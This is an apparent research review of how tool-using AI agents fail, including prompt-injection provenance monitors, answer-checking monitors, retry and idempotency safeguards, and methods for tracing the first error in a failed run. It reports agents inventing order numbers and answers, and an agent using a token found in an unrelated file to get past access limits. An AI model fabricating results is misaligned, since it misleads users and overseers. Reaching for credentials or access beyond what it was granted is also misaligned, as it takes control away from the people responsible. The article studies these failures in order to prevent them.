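That change creates a new gap if call 2 runs unchecked and the tool replies "Order 48213: eligible". By call 3, the made-up number matches a tool output, so step 2 gives it an acceptable origin. PACT tracks the sources behind each tool output, which prevents an attacker's text from gaining trust this way, but a made-up number may have no source to track. The shop would therefore have to check harmless-looking lookups as strictly as payments.

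Checking provenance can't catch a real identifier that belongs to the wrong record. The agents that cancelled the order of another person with the same name had taken the identifier from a search result, so it would have passed step 2.

The automatic labelling also makes mistakes. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right origin to 77.4% of values. Blocking calls also reduces the number of ordinary tasks completed. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, GPT-4o-mini completed 59.8% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 46.4% with PACT. The share of attacks stopped rose from 88.9% without PACT to 100% with it. Fan and colleagues did not measure how many fabricated identifiers PACT would catch.

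Gurram tried a simpler check on the runs with planted errors, comparing each call's arguments with the user's request. The check separated altered runs from undisturbed ones, but partly because the planted errors had replaced values named in the request. Gurram presents the check only as a direction for further work.

### Why origins get lost inside the model

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a basic limit on this approach. A harness can label every value that a tool returns, but the label is lost when the value passes through the model, because the model reads and writes plain text. When an order number reappears in the next call, the harness has to recognise it by comparing characters.

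PACE, another monitor against prompt injection, does this by comparing each argument with the values it has on record. If the model copies 48213 exactly, PACE restores the number's link to the order search. If the model writes "48-213", or joins a street and a city into one line, the comparison finds no match and PACE records a new value without a history. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a value the model rewrote from one it invented.

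Looser matching helps only up to a point. When PACE searches for passwords and other protected values, it ignores differences in capitalisation and spacing and recognises several common encodings. It still misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments. Short, common values also match unrelated text. An order number of 7, for example, would match any 7 in the conversation.

Searching the log can't establish where an alias such as `order-2` came from either, because a "2" could appear there for unrelated reasons. The harness can instead check its own alias table to see whether it issued that label.

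Blocking a call solely because of where the information behind it came from also works poorly, since an agent bases most of its useful work on things it has read. In tests with Qwen-3.8-27B on a sample of AgentDojo tasks, the part of PACE that traces and blocks untrusted influence reduced the share of completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%. Adding a check on whether the user's request authorised the action raised the share to 65.2%.

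### A trial run with simulated tools

The checks so far look at one call at a time, so they can't tell whether the agent has left out a step. Gecko, a system by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, lets the model rehearse the whole task first:

1. The model writes a tool call. Fixed rules check the tool's name and the format of the arguments, and a second model checks their meaning. It would reject "Apple Inc.", for example, where a tool expects the stock symbol AAPL.
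2. If the call is invalid, the model gets an error message. If it is valid, a helper model writes a realistic reply in the tool's format.
3. The helper model updates a short description of the state, such as "apples in cart: 2".
4. When the model has finished, a judge model compares the outcome with a checklist based on the user's request.
5. If something is missing, the model gets feedback and starts again from the original state. It can retry up to three times.
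6. The harness adds the first successful plan to the user's message, and an agent carries out the task with the real tools. If no plan succeeds, the agent works without one.

On a set of simple calls, Gecko's checks caught every format error and rejected no correct arguments. They caught 63% to 71% of errors in meaning, depending on which model did the checking.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rehearsals on the Berkeley leaderboard and on tau²-bench, a successor to tau-bench with shop and airline tasks. The rehearsals improved every tested model's results on both, though none of the models is among today's strongest.

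| Model | Berkeley, without Gecko | Berkeley, with Gecko | tau²-bench, without | tau²-bench, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 84.6% | 54.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.0% | 85.2% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 81.1% | 85.5% | 87.9% |

For GPT-5.5 on tau²-bench, the failure rate fell from 14.5% to 12.1%, so the rehearsals prevented about one failure in six.

Most of the benefit seems to come from judging the whole plan. GPT-4o completed 61.0% of the multi-turn Berkeley tasks on its own and 72.0% with Gecko. The latter score fell to 70.5% without the checks on arguments and to 61.5% without the judge's feedback. However, in a separate test with simulated tools, the judge accepted one in eight failed attempts.

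Rehearsing takes time and money. On the airline tasks, GPT-5-mini used about three times as many tokens with Gecko, and its success rate rose from 57% to 65%. The extra computing doesn't explain the whole gain, because a majority vote among five attempts used even more tokens and reached only 59%.

Gecko's main weakness is that its simulated tools don't contain the real data. A simulated order search has no record of who placed order 48213, so the helper model would have to invent an answer, which might well be that the order qualifies for a refund. The shop's expired token wouldn't cause a simulated search to fail either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Gecko is less suitable for tools that depend on hidden databases or exact conditions at the time of the call.

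For tau²-bench, they therefore ran the read-only tools for real and simulated the ones that change data. This would help Maria only if a lookup revealed the customer's name. In her case, the real lookups would have returned "Eligible, 64 euros" and "Card ending 7731", and the simulated payment would probably have gone to Maria. Even if a simulation succeeds, it is still necessary to check that the real change took effect.

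### A monitor that reads the run

The last group of checks covers what the agent has done so far. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar and colleagues gave their four agents a Monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. After an error appears in the run, the Monitor reviews every later step. It can tell the agent to change course up to five times, for example if the agent keeps repeating a call that will never work.

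This could have helped Maria. The 401 in call 1 would have activated the Monitor, which might then have detected that the order number in call 2 had no source. Call 2 would already have run, but the payment would still have been two calls away.

The Monitor also checks the final answer in four stages. Kaynar and colleagues number them as follows:

1. **Grounding.** Program code picks out the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
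2. **Surface.** If the answer contains no value to check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. **Recompute.** If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, code calculates it again from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before the grounding stage can object, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. **Drift.** A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

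After an objection, the agent gets an instruction and can revise its answer once. Kaynar and colleagues adopted this design after an earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of that version's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

| Version | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Monitor | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |
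| Monitor without the drift stage | 13.4% | 31.9% | 54.7% |
| Monitor with all four stages | 10.8% | 33.0% | 56.3% |

The two Llama models gained most, with correct answers rising from 19% to 39% for the smaller one and from 33% to 55% for the larger. Some of this gain may simply come from a stronger model's good advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer fabricated answers (down 6.9 points) but also fewer correct ones (down 5.7 points). The Monitor also adds an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 steps.

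When data was partial, it reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of these 324 runs, the Monitor never intervened, because a shortened table doesn't look like an error. The final checks couldn't help much either. When an agent adds up half a sales table and reports $32,000, the recompute stage adds up the same half and gets the same total.

### A monitor that did no better than chance

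Gurram's monitor uses only fixed rules and takes about 7 microseconds per run. It withholds the answer after the second tool or format error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool output. It also logs words that express uncertainty, but takes no action on them.

The method did only slightly better than withholding answers at random. In 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

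Even those 4 points depended on lenient scoring by word matching. On the 475 tasks that Gurram's stricter scoring program could check, the agent without the monitor was wrong about 70% of the time. The monitor withheld 186 answers. If it had chosen them at random, about 130 would have been for tasks that the agent got wrong without it, but only 100 were. Chance differences between the two sets of runs explain part of this shortfall, but the result is no evidence that the monitor can pick out wrong answers.

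### Why the two monitors differ

Both monitors check whether the answer's numbers appear in the tool outputs. Gurram's monitor flags an answer if any number is missing, even if it is list numbering or part of a date. Only 24% of the answers withheld under this rule were wrong by the lenient scoring. Kaynar and colleagues' Monitor recalculates totals first and flags an answer only if it can find none of the main values.

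The consequences of an objection also differ, because an agent can fix its mistake if it gets a second chance but not if its answer is withheld. Kaynar and colleagues also made sure every task had another route to the answer, so there was usually something better for the agent to find.

The errors also differed, in that many of those that triggered Gurram's monitor were malformed calls. These largely disappeared once the harness showed the models which arguments the tools take. After that change, the rule about repeated errors applied in only 2.7% of runs.

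Kaynar and colleagues didn't compare their Monitor with withholding answers at random, but their figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 allow a rough comparison. With the Monitor, the share of runs with correct answers fell from 62.9% to 57.2%, a loss of about one correct answer in eleven. Withholding one answer in eleven at random would have reduced fabricated answers by about 1.7 percentage points, and the Monitor reduced them by 6.9. So the Monitor distinguished good answers from bad ones, even for the model that lost correct answers.

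Neither monitor can reliably detect a normal-looking result that is wrong or incomplete. Gurram's error rule applied in 3.2% of runs with a planted wrong argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one. A better monitor would also struggle with the sales table, because nothing in the run shows that half the rows are missing. If the tool reported "20 of 40 rows", a one-line rule could catch the missing rows.

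## How should an agent recover during a run?

Catching a failed call helps only if the agent then responds correctly. In Maria's refund, the first call returned a 401, and the agent invented an order number when it should have gotten a new access token and searched for her orders again.

### Matching the response to the fault

| Early error | Response | When to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Passing fault, such as a rate limit or a 503 (service temporarily unavailable) | Wait, then repeat the same call | After one or two repeats |
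| Expired token | Refresh it or log in again, then repeat the call | If the server refuses the new token too |
| Missing credential | Ask a person for it | If nobody can supply it |
| Permission denied | Use another permitted source, or ask for access | At once, if neither is possible |
| Identifier that matches nothing | Search for the record again, or ask the user | If the search doesn't settle which record is meant |
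| Wrong tool name | Reread the tool list | If no listed tool does the job |
| Incomplete or garbled result | Repeat the call once | After that, treat the data as unavailable |

Several of these rules come from the Monitor's instructions in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They forbid repeating a call after a 401, which suits a test where nobody could renew the login, but repeating the call makes sense once the agent has a fresh token. *EDGE* (2026) includes similar repair rules. If a credential is missing, the agent should ask for it or stop, and must not invent one or claim that the setup succeeded.

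The harness has to carry out some of these responses, because it usually holds the refresh token and it fetches the tool list. An MCP server can notify the harness when its tools change, but the new list reaches the model only if the harness adds it to the model's context.

Repeating a call after a lasting denial uses up steps without changing the result. Kaynar and colleagues gave agents 20 steps per run. When a fault never cleared, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times found the correct answer in 10.9% of runs, compared with 45.1% for agents that repeated it at most once. Agents may repeat calls most when they have few alternatives, so the repeats probably don't explain the whole gap.

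Agents also give up on calls that would have worked on a second try. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on temporary faults. Five of them retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never retried.

### What an error message must contain

To choose the right response, an agent needs information about what failed, whether the same call could work later, and which of its own tools could fix the problem. Many error messages leave out the last point because they were written for human developers. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) surveyed 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Nearly all included a cause, and 949 included a suggested next step. Of the 67 suggestions for credential errors, 62 involved running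 a terminal command, changing a configuration or visiting a web page, none of which an agent limited to the server's tools can do.

Xu and Wu then made one call fail in each of 168 scenarios from the Berkeley leaderboard and changed only the error text. The table shows how often five GPT models recovered from three of the seven kinds of failure.

| Error text | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
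|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| The cause alone | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| The cause and a general instruction, such as "Wait before retrying." | 84% | 28% | 6% |
| The cause and the tool to call | 84% | 53% | 88% |
| The cause and a step the agent can't take | 45% | 0% | 8% |

GPT-6 Astra, the largest model tested, had the largest drop in recovery when an error message included an instruction it could not follow. It recovered from 75% of expired logins when the message gave only the cause, but from 6% when the message also asked it to run a terminal command. In most of these failures, it left the user to fix the login, although it had a login tool.

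In the rate-limit tests, the vaguest error message worked far better than an accurate one. Agents often tried again after "Operation failed." but usually stopped after reading about the limit. However, the simulated limit cleared immediately, whereas a real service might have refused the repeated call. The agents also had no clock, so they couldn't wait as instructed. A harness can handle the wait and then repeat the call.

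When the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field or a wrong unit, the error text made almost no difference. The model could see its call and work out the correction. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) points out that this is harder when the rule exists only inside one company. If Maria's shop requires a photo for refunds above 50 euros, the model can't discover that from a bare 400 error.

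Developers who can't rewrite a server's messages can filter them. Xu and Wu prompted a small model, in one sentence, to delete suggested steps from the messages before the agent saw them. This raised the recovery rate for the impossible login instruction from 45% to 82%. The filter probably wouldn't help with rate limits, because it leaves only the cause of the error, and that was rarely enough for agents to recover from them.

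### How errors reach the model under MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes protocol errors from tool execution errors. A protocol error is a problem with the request itself, such as an unknown tool name. Tool execution errors include failed services, invalid values and violations of business rules, and the server returns them as results with `isError` set to true. Clients should pass tool execution errors to the model but may withhold protocol errors.

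Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for TypeScript developers, defines a protocol error as one the model never sees, so an agent that invents a tool name may never learn what went wrong. To let the model correct the name, the harness should pass on the error and the current tool list.

Errors about invalid arguments used to not belong clearly to either category. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal that MCP has since adopted, describes the coding tool Cursor sending a flight-booking service the same past date three times because the model never received the server's reason for rejecting it. These errors now count as tool execution errors, so the model receives the message that the date must be in the future and can try another.

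*Handling errors*, a Model Context Protocol guide for Python developers, suggests showing the model any error that a smarter model could have avoided. It also warns against returning an error message as an ordinary result, because the call is then flagged as successful. Its advice on skipped steps is more doubtful. It recommends a protocol error when "the caller skipped a required step", on the grounds that no retry by the model would help. That may be true of steps the client software must take, but the agents in *ToolSandbox* could complete a skipped step because they saw the resulting error.

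When a credential is missing, the server can reply that it needs more input. The harness then asks the user and resends the call with the answer. If the user completes the step elsewhere, such as on a login page, the server no longer sends a completion notice under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol rules, so the client finds out by retrying the original request.

A timeout may come from the client's own software rather than the server. The Model Context Protocol warns developers not to let such local errors be mistaken for errors received from the server. A local timeout shows only that no answer arrived in time, so the server may already have acted.

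### When the outcome is unknown

Suppose the agent has found Maria's real order and sends her refund of 64 euros. The payment company pays, but the connection breaks before its reply arrives, so the agent sees a timeout. If the agent repeats the call, Maria may receive 128 euros. But the agent could also see a timeout if the request had never arrived, and in that case she would get nothing if it assumed that the payment went through.

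Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe four ways in which a tool's reply can fail to match what it did:

| Failure mode | In Maria's refund | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The company pays, but the reply is lost | Look for the refund before paying again |
| Delayed visibility | The refund exists, but a lookup reads an older copy of the data | Wait and look again |
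| Partial success | The money moves, but the order still shows as unpaid | Check every required change and complete the missing ones |
| Stale conflict | A colleague changes the order after the agent has read it | Read the order again and reconsider the refund |

Their solution is a wrapper, a layer of software around the tool. For Maria's refund, it would work like this:

1. The wrapper sends the payment request with an idempotency key, a label that identifies this particular refund.
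2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper passes it on.
3. If the outcome is unclear, the wrapper waits and then looks up the refunds on the order.
4. If it finds the full refund, it reports success and doesn't pay again.
5. If the refund is missing, it repeats the request with the same key. A payment company that supports such keys will recognise a repeat and won't pay twice.
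6. If the lookup is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again, up to a fixed limit.

When the published procedure reaches its limit, it returns "failure". Returning "unknown" would be safer, because a colleague who reads "failure" might pay Maria by hand.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, in a simulated office. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the high fault level, for example, the probability was 35% for timeouts and 25% for delayed visibility. Each percentage below comes from 25 runs.

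| Task and fault level | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper | Duplicates without wrapper | Duplicates with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

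The comparison is biased toward the wrapper because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to omit keys. The success test also evidently didn't catch every duplicate action, since the customer task succeeded in every wrapper run at the high fault level even though a fifth of those runs contained duplicates.

A separate test on the customer task suggests that checking matters more than retrying. The agent succeeded in about 58% of runs when it retried without checking, 80% when it checked and never retried, and 72% when it checked and retried if necessary. Mansoor and colleagues regard the last two results as comparable.

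### What safe repeats leave open

An idempotency key can stop Maria from being paid twice, but it doesn't show whether she has been paid at all. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested these two problems separately. He recorded 96 model responses and replayed them in 7,513 trials on each of two computers to test the same proposed actions under different faults and safeguards.

The full system kept a ledger of every action, sent a key with each request, and asked the outside system what had happened after a crash. Xu calls this last step reconciliation. The results were the same on both computers:

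| Version | Repeated actions | Outcome unclear after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Ledger and keys, without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Full system | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

Without reconciliation, keys and a ledger prevented every duplicate but left every outcome in the crash test unclear. In Maria's case, the shop would know it hadn't paid twice but not whether to send a receipt. In a later test with lost or delayed replies on the Linux machine, the version without reconciliation completed none of 100 actions, while the full system completed all 100.

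Xu also removed the ledger functions while keeping the other safeguards. Recovery fell from 300 of 300 cases to 200 of 300, though there were still no duplicates.

Some actions changed a case only if it was still in the expected state. Even without keys, none of these took effect twice in the tests with lost or delayed replies. A shop could do the same by allowing a refund only while the order's status is "paid".

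The full system handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. Some of that slowdown may come from its tamper-proof records, which recovery doesn't require. When it couldn't save those records, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Xu built all the versions and the simulated outside system himself, so the results show what each safeguard can do but not how often real services need it.

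### Letting the harness choose the repair

A harness can also choose the repair itself. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a harness that classifies each fault and selects a response, such as repeating the call, correcting an argument or switching tools. It then checks the result and counts the attempt against a fixed budget. It tries small repairs before replanning the task, because a new plan may discard correct work.

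The evaluation used 100 invented tasks with simulated tools and seven kinds of fault. The main test covered several fault levels, and a second test limited the number of repairs.

| Strategy | Success in main test | Success with one repair | Success with five repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat failed steps | 94.5% | 85.3% | 99.2% |
| Plan again from the start | 93.8% | 88.2% | 99.3% |
| Match the repair to the fault | 98.8% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

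Matching the repair to the fault helped most when the agent had only one attempt. With five attempts, the strategies performed almost equally well. In a separate test, removing the fault classifier lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%.

These tests did not use a live model. In separate tests that did, all three strategies completed all 30 of their runs. Babu and Agrawal designed the faults as well as the repair rules, so the faults fitted the available repairs unusually well. Real agents often struggle to diagnose the fault. Tian and colleagues found that a short hint helped far more than extra attempts did.

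### Keeping work that succeeded

Starting a task again can waste correct results and repeat actions with side effects. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model call tools by writing short pieces of Python in a notebook that stays open throughout the task. If the code has fetched 50 orders and fails on the next line, the orders are still in memory, so the model can fix that line and continue.

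In 70 of the benchmark's 240 tasks, a tool failed temporarily and worked on the next call. The comparison system also let models write code, but it discarded the variables after running each piece.

| Model | Success without saved variables | Success with I-PTC | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.3% | 72.9% | 92.6 → 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 85.7% | 74.6 → 66.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.6% | 82.4% | 134.3 → 107.7 |

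Saved variables don't explain all of these gains, because I-PTC also lets the model look up tool descriptions as needed and adds corrections to those descriptions after failures. Both GPT models improved by a similar amount on tasks without planted failures. Across the whole benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with I-PTC than with the comparison system. None of these models is among today's strongest.

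Updating the corrections to tool descriptions after every task reduced repeated mistakes, cutting tool errors across 100 tasks from about 181 to 82, but the success rate didn't rise. A wrong correction could mislead later runs, and Mao and colleagues recommend checking corrections before saving them. The notebook can preserve mistakes too. If a variable holds the invented order number 48213, later code will keep using it.

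### Undoing earlier steps

Restarting the notebook would clear that variable, but it wouldn't return the money paid to Jonas Weber. Changes outside the agent's environment need separate repairs. Database engineers use a method called a saga, which splits a long job into steps and defines a compensating action for each. For example, a compensating action might cancel a payment or release a reserved item.

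An agent that finds a source error should first stop all work that depends on it. It can then compensate for any later calls that changed something, usually starting with the latest. In Maria's case, only the payment changed a record. The agent would cancel it, check that the cancellation had gone through, and then search for her real order. The agent couldn't undo its read of Jonas Weber's payment details, so the shop might have to tell him about it.

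Restoring a backup is simpler, but it also removes valid changes made since the backup. Some actions, such as sending an email that the customer has already read, have no reliable compensation, so it makes sense to leave them until last and to check the recipient and amount just before taking them. Xu mentions sagas as earlier work but didn't test compensating actions.

### Failed attempts in the context

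A failed call left in the context can encourage a model to repeat it, but removing the call hides evidence the model needs. Woo and colleagues compared these options using the same error note and advice. When they deleted the failed call and its result, Llama models often kept going after errors the models couldn't fix. Keeping the failed call and adding the note as a new message avoided this problem, though no arrangement was best for every model.

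The added message raised success on explicit errors in ToolMaze by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The message stated what kind of action to take, so part of this benefit came from the harness's diagnosis. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's benchmark, which includes plausible wrong values.

The software places its note where a user's message would appear, but labels it as coming from the tool runtime. Without that label, a model might mistake the note for the user's words and read it as permission. In Pakhomov and colleagues' test, a false record of success made later results worse, so the note also has to be true.

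### When to stop

An agent should stop when its repair budget runs out or when every remaining repair exceeds its permissions. It should then report which changes it has confirmed, which outcomes it doesn't know, and what a person needs to do. For Maria's lost payment reply, the agent could write, "The 64-euro refund may have gone through. Check the payment account before sending another."

An agent can also stop too early, as GPT-6 Astra did in its needless requests for a login. Before stopping, an agent should check whether one of its permitted tools can fix the problem.

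### Who may change access?

Kaynar and colleagues also tested letting agents repair file permissions themselves, which their main test banned. On 24 tasks with a locked file, lifting the ban raised DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers from 9.7% to 81.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose only from 0% to 4.2%, so weaker models may gain little from being allowed to make these repairs.

The researchers planted the lock as a fault in these tasks, and unlocking the file was a legitimate way to finish. A person who locked a file by mistake would probably want the agent to unlock it. But someone may also lock a payroll file to keep the agent out, and both files return the same error. The experiment measured whether agents could remove a lock, but not whether they could tell which locks to leave in place. The agent at PocketOS took similar initiative when it used a token from an unrelated file.

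When an agent is denied access to a file or account, the person or organisation responsible for it should decide whether to grant access. The user who gave the agent its task may not have that authority, since an employee can't necessarily grant access to a colleague's records. The agent is poorly placed to decide because error messages rarely include the reason for a restriction.

Owners can make many of these decisions before a run. A developer might let the agent change permissions on temporary files it has created, but require approval for everything else. An approval request should name the file, the exact change and the reason. MCP's guidance also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that clients ask for confirmation before sensitive operations.

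If a user has provided a login for a service, the agent can normally use it again when the session expires. Finding a different key on the computer doesn't give the agent permission to use it. If nobody is available to approve access during an overnight job, the agent can finish the work that doesn't need that access and leave the request for the morning.

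## How can the first error be traced, and can models be trained on it?

When an agent stops early or finishes a job badly, an engineer has to find out what to fix. In Maria's refund, the engineer can trace the failure to call 2 by reading five calls. Real logs can run to more than a hundred steps, so researchers have tried using language models to read them. The same diagnosis could help in training, because knowing only that a run failed doesn't show a model which step to change.

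### What counts as the source

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the source error in a failed run as the earliest decisive step. A step is decisive if the run could have succeeded with that step corrected, all earlier steps unchanged, and all later steps also done correctly. In Maria's case, a correct call 4 would also have saved the money, but call 2 is the source error because it came first.

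You can't always tell from a log which error caused a failure. Diao and colleagues give the example of a failed run with two errors, where either one might have been enough to ruin the run, or it might have taken both. Correcting the first error would rescue the run only if both were needed, but the log is the same in either case. Telling the cases apart would require running the task again with one error corrected, which is rarely possible with real customers and payments.

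Failed runs also contain many errors that didn't cause the failure. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, of which only one per run was the source of the failure. Agents later repaired 205 of the other 331, while 104 persisted to the end and 22 were harmless, such as a miscount that no later step used. The first error in the log will therefore often be one that the agent later repaired.

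### How often models find the right step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time. The best accuracy for identifying the exact step was 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, then among the strongest reasoning models, were not accurate enough to be useful.

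*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a classification of agent errors and a debugging method that gives the diagnosis back to the agent. When Qi and colleagues ran this method on seven sets of failed runs, it found the exact step of the error in 23.7% of cases on average.

Their own system, TRAJDEBUG, works in three stages:

1. For each step, a model looks for a conflict with the task, an earlier result or the step's own reasoning. It must quote both the mistake and the text that contradicts it, or the system discards the finding. Older parts of the log appear only as summaries, to save space.
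2. The system groups findings that concern the same fact or rule. It then drops errors that the agent repaired cheaply and errors that left no trace in the outcome.
3. A model chooses the source error from those that remain.

The table shows how often each method named the exact step. The customer-service runs averaged 29 steps and the coding runs 120.

| Method | Customer service | Coding | Average of all seven sets |
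|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDebugger, the 2025 debugging method | 26.0% | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked directly | 42.8% | 17.4% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asked directly | 45.3% | 17.4% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly | 52.5% | 17.4% | 31.3% |
| TRAJDEBUG, using Qwen3-235B | 52.8% | 24.4% | 34.1% |

Even the best method picked the wrong step about two times in three. The fairest comparison is between the two Qwen3 rows, where the three stages added 8.4 points. Much of the progress since 2025 seems to have come from better models. On the 184 Who&When runs in this test, Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact step in about 41% when asked directly, and TRAJDEBUG found it in about 40%. Those figures may not be strictly comparable with the original 14.2%, since the set-ups could differ. None of the models in the table is among today's strongest.

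An imperfect diagnosis can still help. Qi and colleagues gave diagnoses to GLM-5.1, an open model, and had it retry the tasks it had failed. Its average success rate across three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. But diagnoses made by directly asking a model raised it almost as much, to 87.3%, and some tasks would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without any diagnosis.

A second test is more convincing because it used new tasks. TRAJDEBUG's advice, drawn from a third of the tasks, raised success on the rest by 5.7 points, compared with only 0.3 points for advice obtained by asking the model directly.

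### When one run contains several errors

Fixing only the source of a failure could leave other faults in the run, so an engineer may want to find every error. *EDGE* searches for all these errors using a map of which kinds tend to follow which.

The system builds the map from labeled logs. It draws an arrow from error A to error B if A usually comes first and B is more common in runs that contain A. It then tests some arrows by repairing A in a log, holding all tool outputs fixed, and having a model continue the run. If B tends to disappear, the system treats the arrow as causal. One such arrow leads from formatting errors to failures in handling context.

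To diagnose a new run, a model first lists the errors it finds. It then uses the map to identify other errors that often follow from these, and checks the log for them.

With the map, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for naming the kinds of error in general research tasks rose from 33.5 to 42.1 out of 100. F1 falls when a model misses errors or reports false ones. However, the model's accuracy in locating errors fell from 35.7% to 30.2%. It got both the kind and the place right in 15.3% of cases, up from 13.7%. In coding logs, that figure was only 2.0%.

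With the map, Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score on the research tasks fell from 37.1 to 30.3, but most of the other models got better at naming errors. Two models also improved on logs that weren't used to build the map, so the gains don't depend entirely on overlap with the test data. The map shows which errors tend to occur together but not where they occur in a particular run, which probably explains why it helps less with locating them.

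### Faults that start outside the agent

Sometimes the first fault is in a tool or network connection rather than in any step the agent took. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find such faults in telemetry, the record of timings, inputs, outputs and error codes that monitoring software keeps. They planted ten kinds of fault in five multi-agent applications, which produced 250 faulty runs, and added 25 normal ones.

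DeepSeek-v4-pro, the best of five models, named the right kind of fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% expected from random guessing. Its first choice of component was right in 31% of the runs that had a location to find. It got both right in 22%.

Accuracy varied widely by type of failure. DeepSeek's top three answers included the right one in 24 of 25 runs where a tool returned an error, but in only 4 of 25 where the tool returned altered data. It found one of 25 cases in which a safety check had wrongly approved a request. A log that records "approved" looks the same whether or not the approval was correct. When run again, the model gave a different first answer in nearly half the cases, although its overall accuracy barely changed.

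A log of a normal run on the same input made some of these faults easier to identify. With the log, Qwen3-14B's top three answers included the correct fault 55 percentage points more often for oversized responses and 35 points more often for slow tools. The log didn't help with wrongly approved requests, and it made altered data slightly harder to identify. An operator could keep logs of successful refunds for such comparisons, though real customers seldom send identical requests.

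Another approach is to test a diagnosis on new tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) uses explanations of failures to write further tests that a computer can run and check. For example, an agent that analyses data but doesn't save the spreadsheet may also leave the results of a database query unsaved. If it fails both tests, the engineer has found a general weakness rather than one bad run.

### Tracing an error inside a single call

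The methods so far rely on a language model's judgement. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) instead uses fixed rules, which give the same verdict every time. But it only traces errors within a single tool call, from choosing the tool to interpreting the result, and doesn't test chains in which one call depends on another.

The researchers disturbed this process at four points:

- **Tool interface:** a tool has a cryptic name, a vague description or a near twin.
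- **User's request:** the request is indirect, incomplete, distracting or contradictory.
- **Tool output:** the result has renamed fields, missing data, wrong values or competing answers.
- **Runtime:** the tool is unavailable, returns a mixture of old and new results, or reports its failure unclearly.

They tested seven models with 16 simulated tools and recorded 15,456 results, including results without any disturbance. A program then traced each failure as follows:

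1. It checks the model's output in a fixed order. Did the model make a call, in a valid format, to a tool that exists? Was it the right tool, with all the required arguments and the right values? Did the task succeed? The answers give the visible error, or symptom.
2. It compares the symptom with two lists for the planted disturbance. One holds the errors that the disturbance should cause directly, and the other holds errors that could follow from those.
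3. If the symptom is on the second list, the program goes back to the earliest stage that could explain it and records that stage as the source.
4. If the source is on neither list, the program flags the case.

A cryptic name might lead a model to choose the wrong tool and then fill in arguments to suit it. The symptom is a wrong argument, but the source is the choice of tool. Zheng and colleagues call this a cascade, and the cascade rate is the share of failures in which symptom and source differ.

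| Point of disturbance | Successful tasks | Failures | Cascade rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 91.8% | 247 | 35.2% |
| User's request | 77.3% | 917 | 10.8% |
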